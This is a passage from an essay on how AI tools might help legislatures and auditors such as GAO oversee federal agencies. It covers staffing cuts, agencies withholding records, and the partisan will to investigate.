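The executive has far more people and money for AI than its overseers. GAO counted 126 AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, and nine months later it counted ten of its own. Brown (2026), who leads GAO, asked Congress in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* for enough money to employ 3,210 people. That is 10.2% fewer than GAO had at the end of the 2024 financial year, and roughly one GAO employee for every 900 federal employees. Almost 200 people had recently left, and the technology group was hit "particularly hard", according to FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures*.

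The House spends very little on AI tools. POPVOX's *Expenditure trend scan* identified $71,000 of such spending in the first three months of 2026, which was 3.5 times as much as a year earlier but only about $160 for each of the 435 members. The total includes only purchases that POPVOX could recognise as AI.

The gap in resources matters less than it appears from these numbers, because an auditor's sample doesn't have to grow with the agency and a committee can buy much the same chatbot as a department. Agencies are also losing experts. One IRS research group told GAO it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full or part time. What overseers lack most is probably people who know which questions to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. Buying chatbots doesn't provide those people, and GAO is shrinking.

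### Records that agencies withhold

No tool can read a document that an agency refuses to hand over, as GAO found when it audited DOGE. Alice works largely because Brazilian public bodies have to publish their tenders, so it doesn't depend on an official's cooperation in each case. To get the same advantage with automated agencies, a legislature would have to require them to publish threshold changes, error rates and appeal results in a standard machine-readable format.

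AI can help find some gaps in agencies' records. A program could list every document that a record cites but doesn't contain, or compare thousands of software contracts with an agency's AI inventory. But neither check would reveal a decision that officials made by phone. Once a gap is found, only a subpoena, a lawsuit or a threat to the agency's budget can fill it.

### Majorities that don't want to look

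Caputo concedes that his tool is no substitute for "congressional will", and strong evidence suggests that this will is often lacking. Committees tend to go easier on a president of their own party. In 2025, Republican-led House appropriators tried to weaken GAO, Congress's own auditor, by cutting its funding nearly in half and limiting its ability to sue over money the administration withheld, according to Roll Call's *Legislative Branch hearing sidesteps last year's drama* (2026). Dodaro warned that the cut would remove at least 2,200 people, or 63% of the staff, MeriTalk reported. Congress adopted neither proposal and kept GAO's budget flat.

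AI can help a legislative minority read public records, though it would not have helped House Democrats subpoena Elon Musk in June 2025. The time saved probably helps the minority more than the majority because the minority usually has fewer committee staff. If its staff find something embarrassing in a routine search, they can alert the public through the press. This could be especially useful in parliaments, where the government's own side normally controls the committees.

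US House staff have had the secure chatbot since June 2026, under a majority from the president's party. Democrats take over in January 2027 with much the same software, which will provide a rough test of whether the chatbot or the majority party has more effect on oversight. If committees suddenly ask many more questions about how agencies use AI, the change of majority will be a better explanation than the chatbot.
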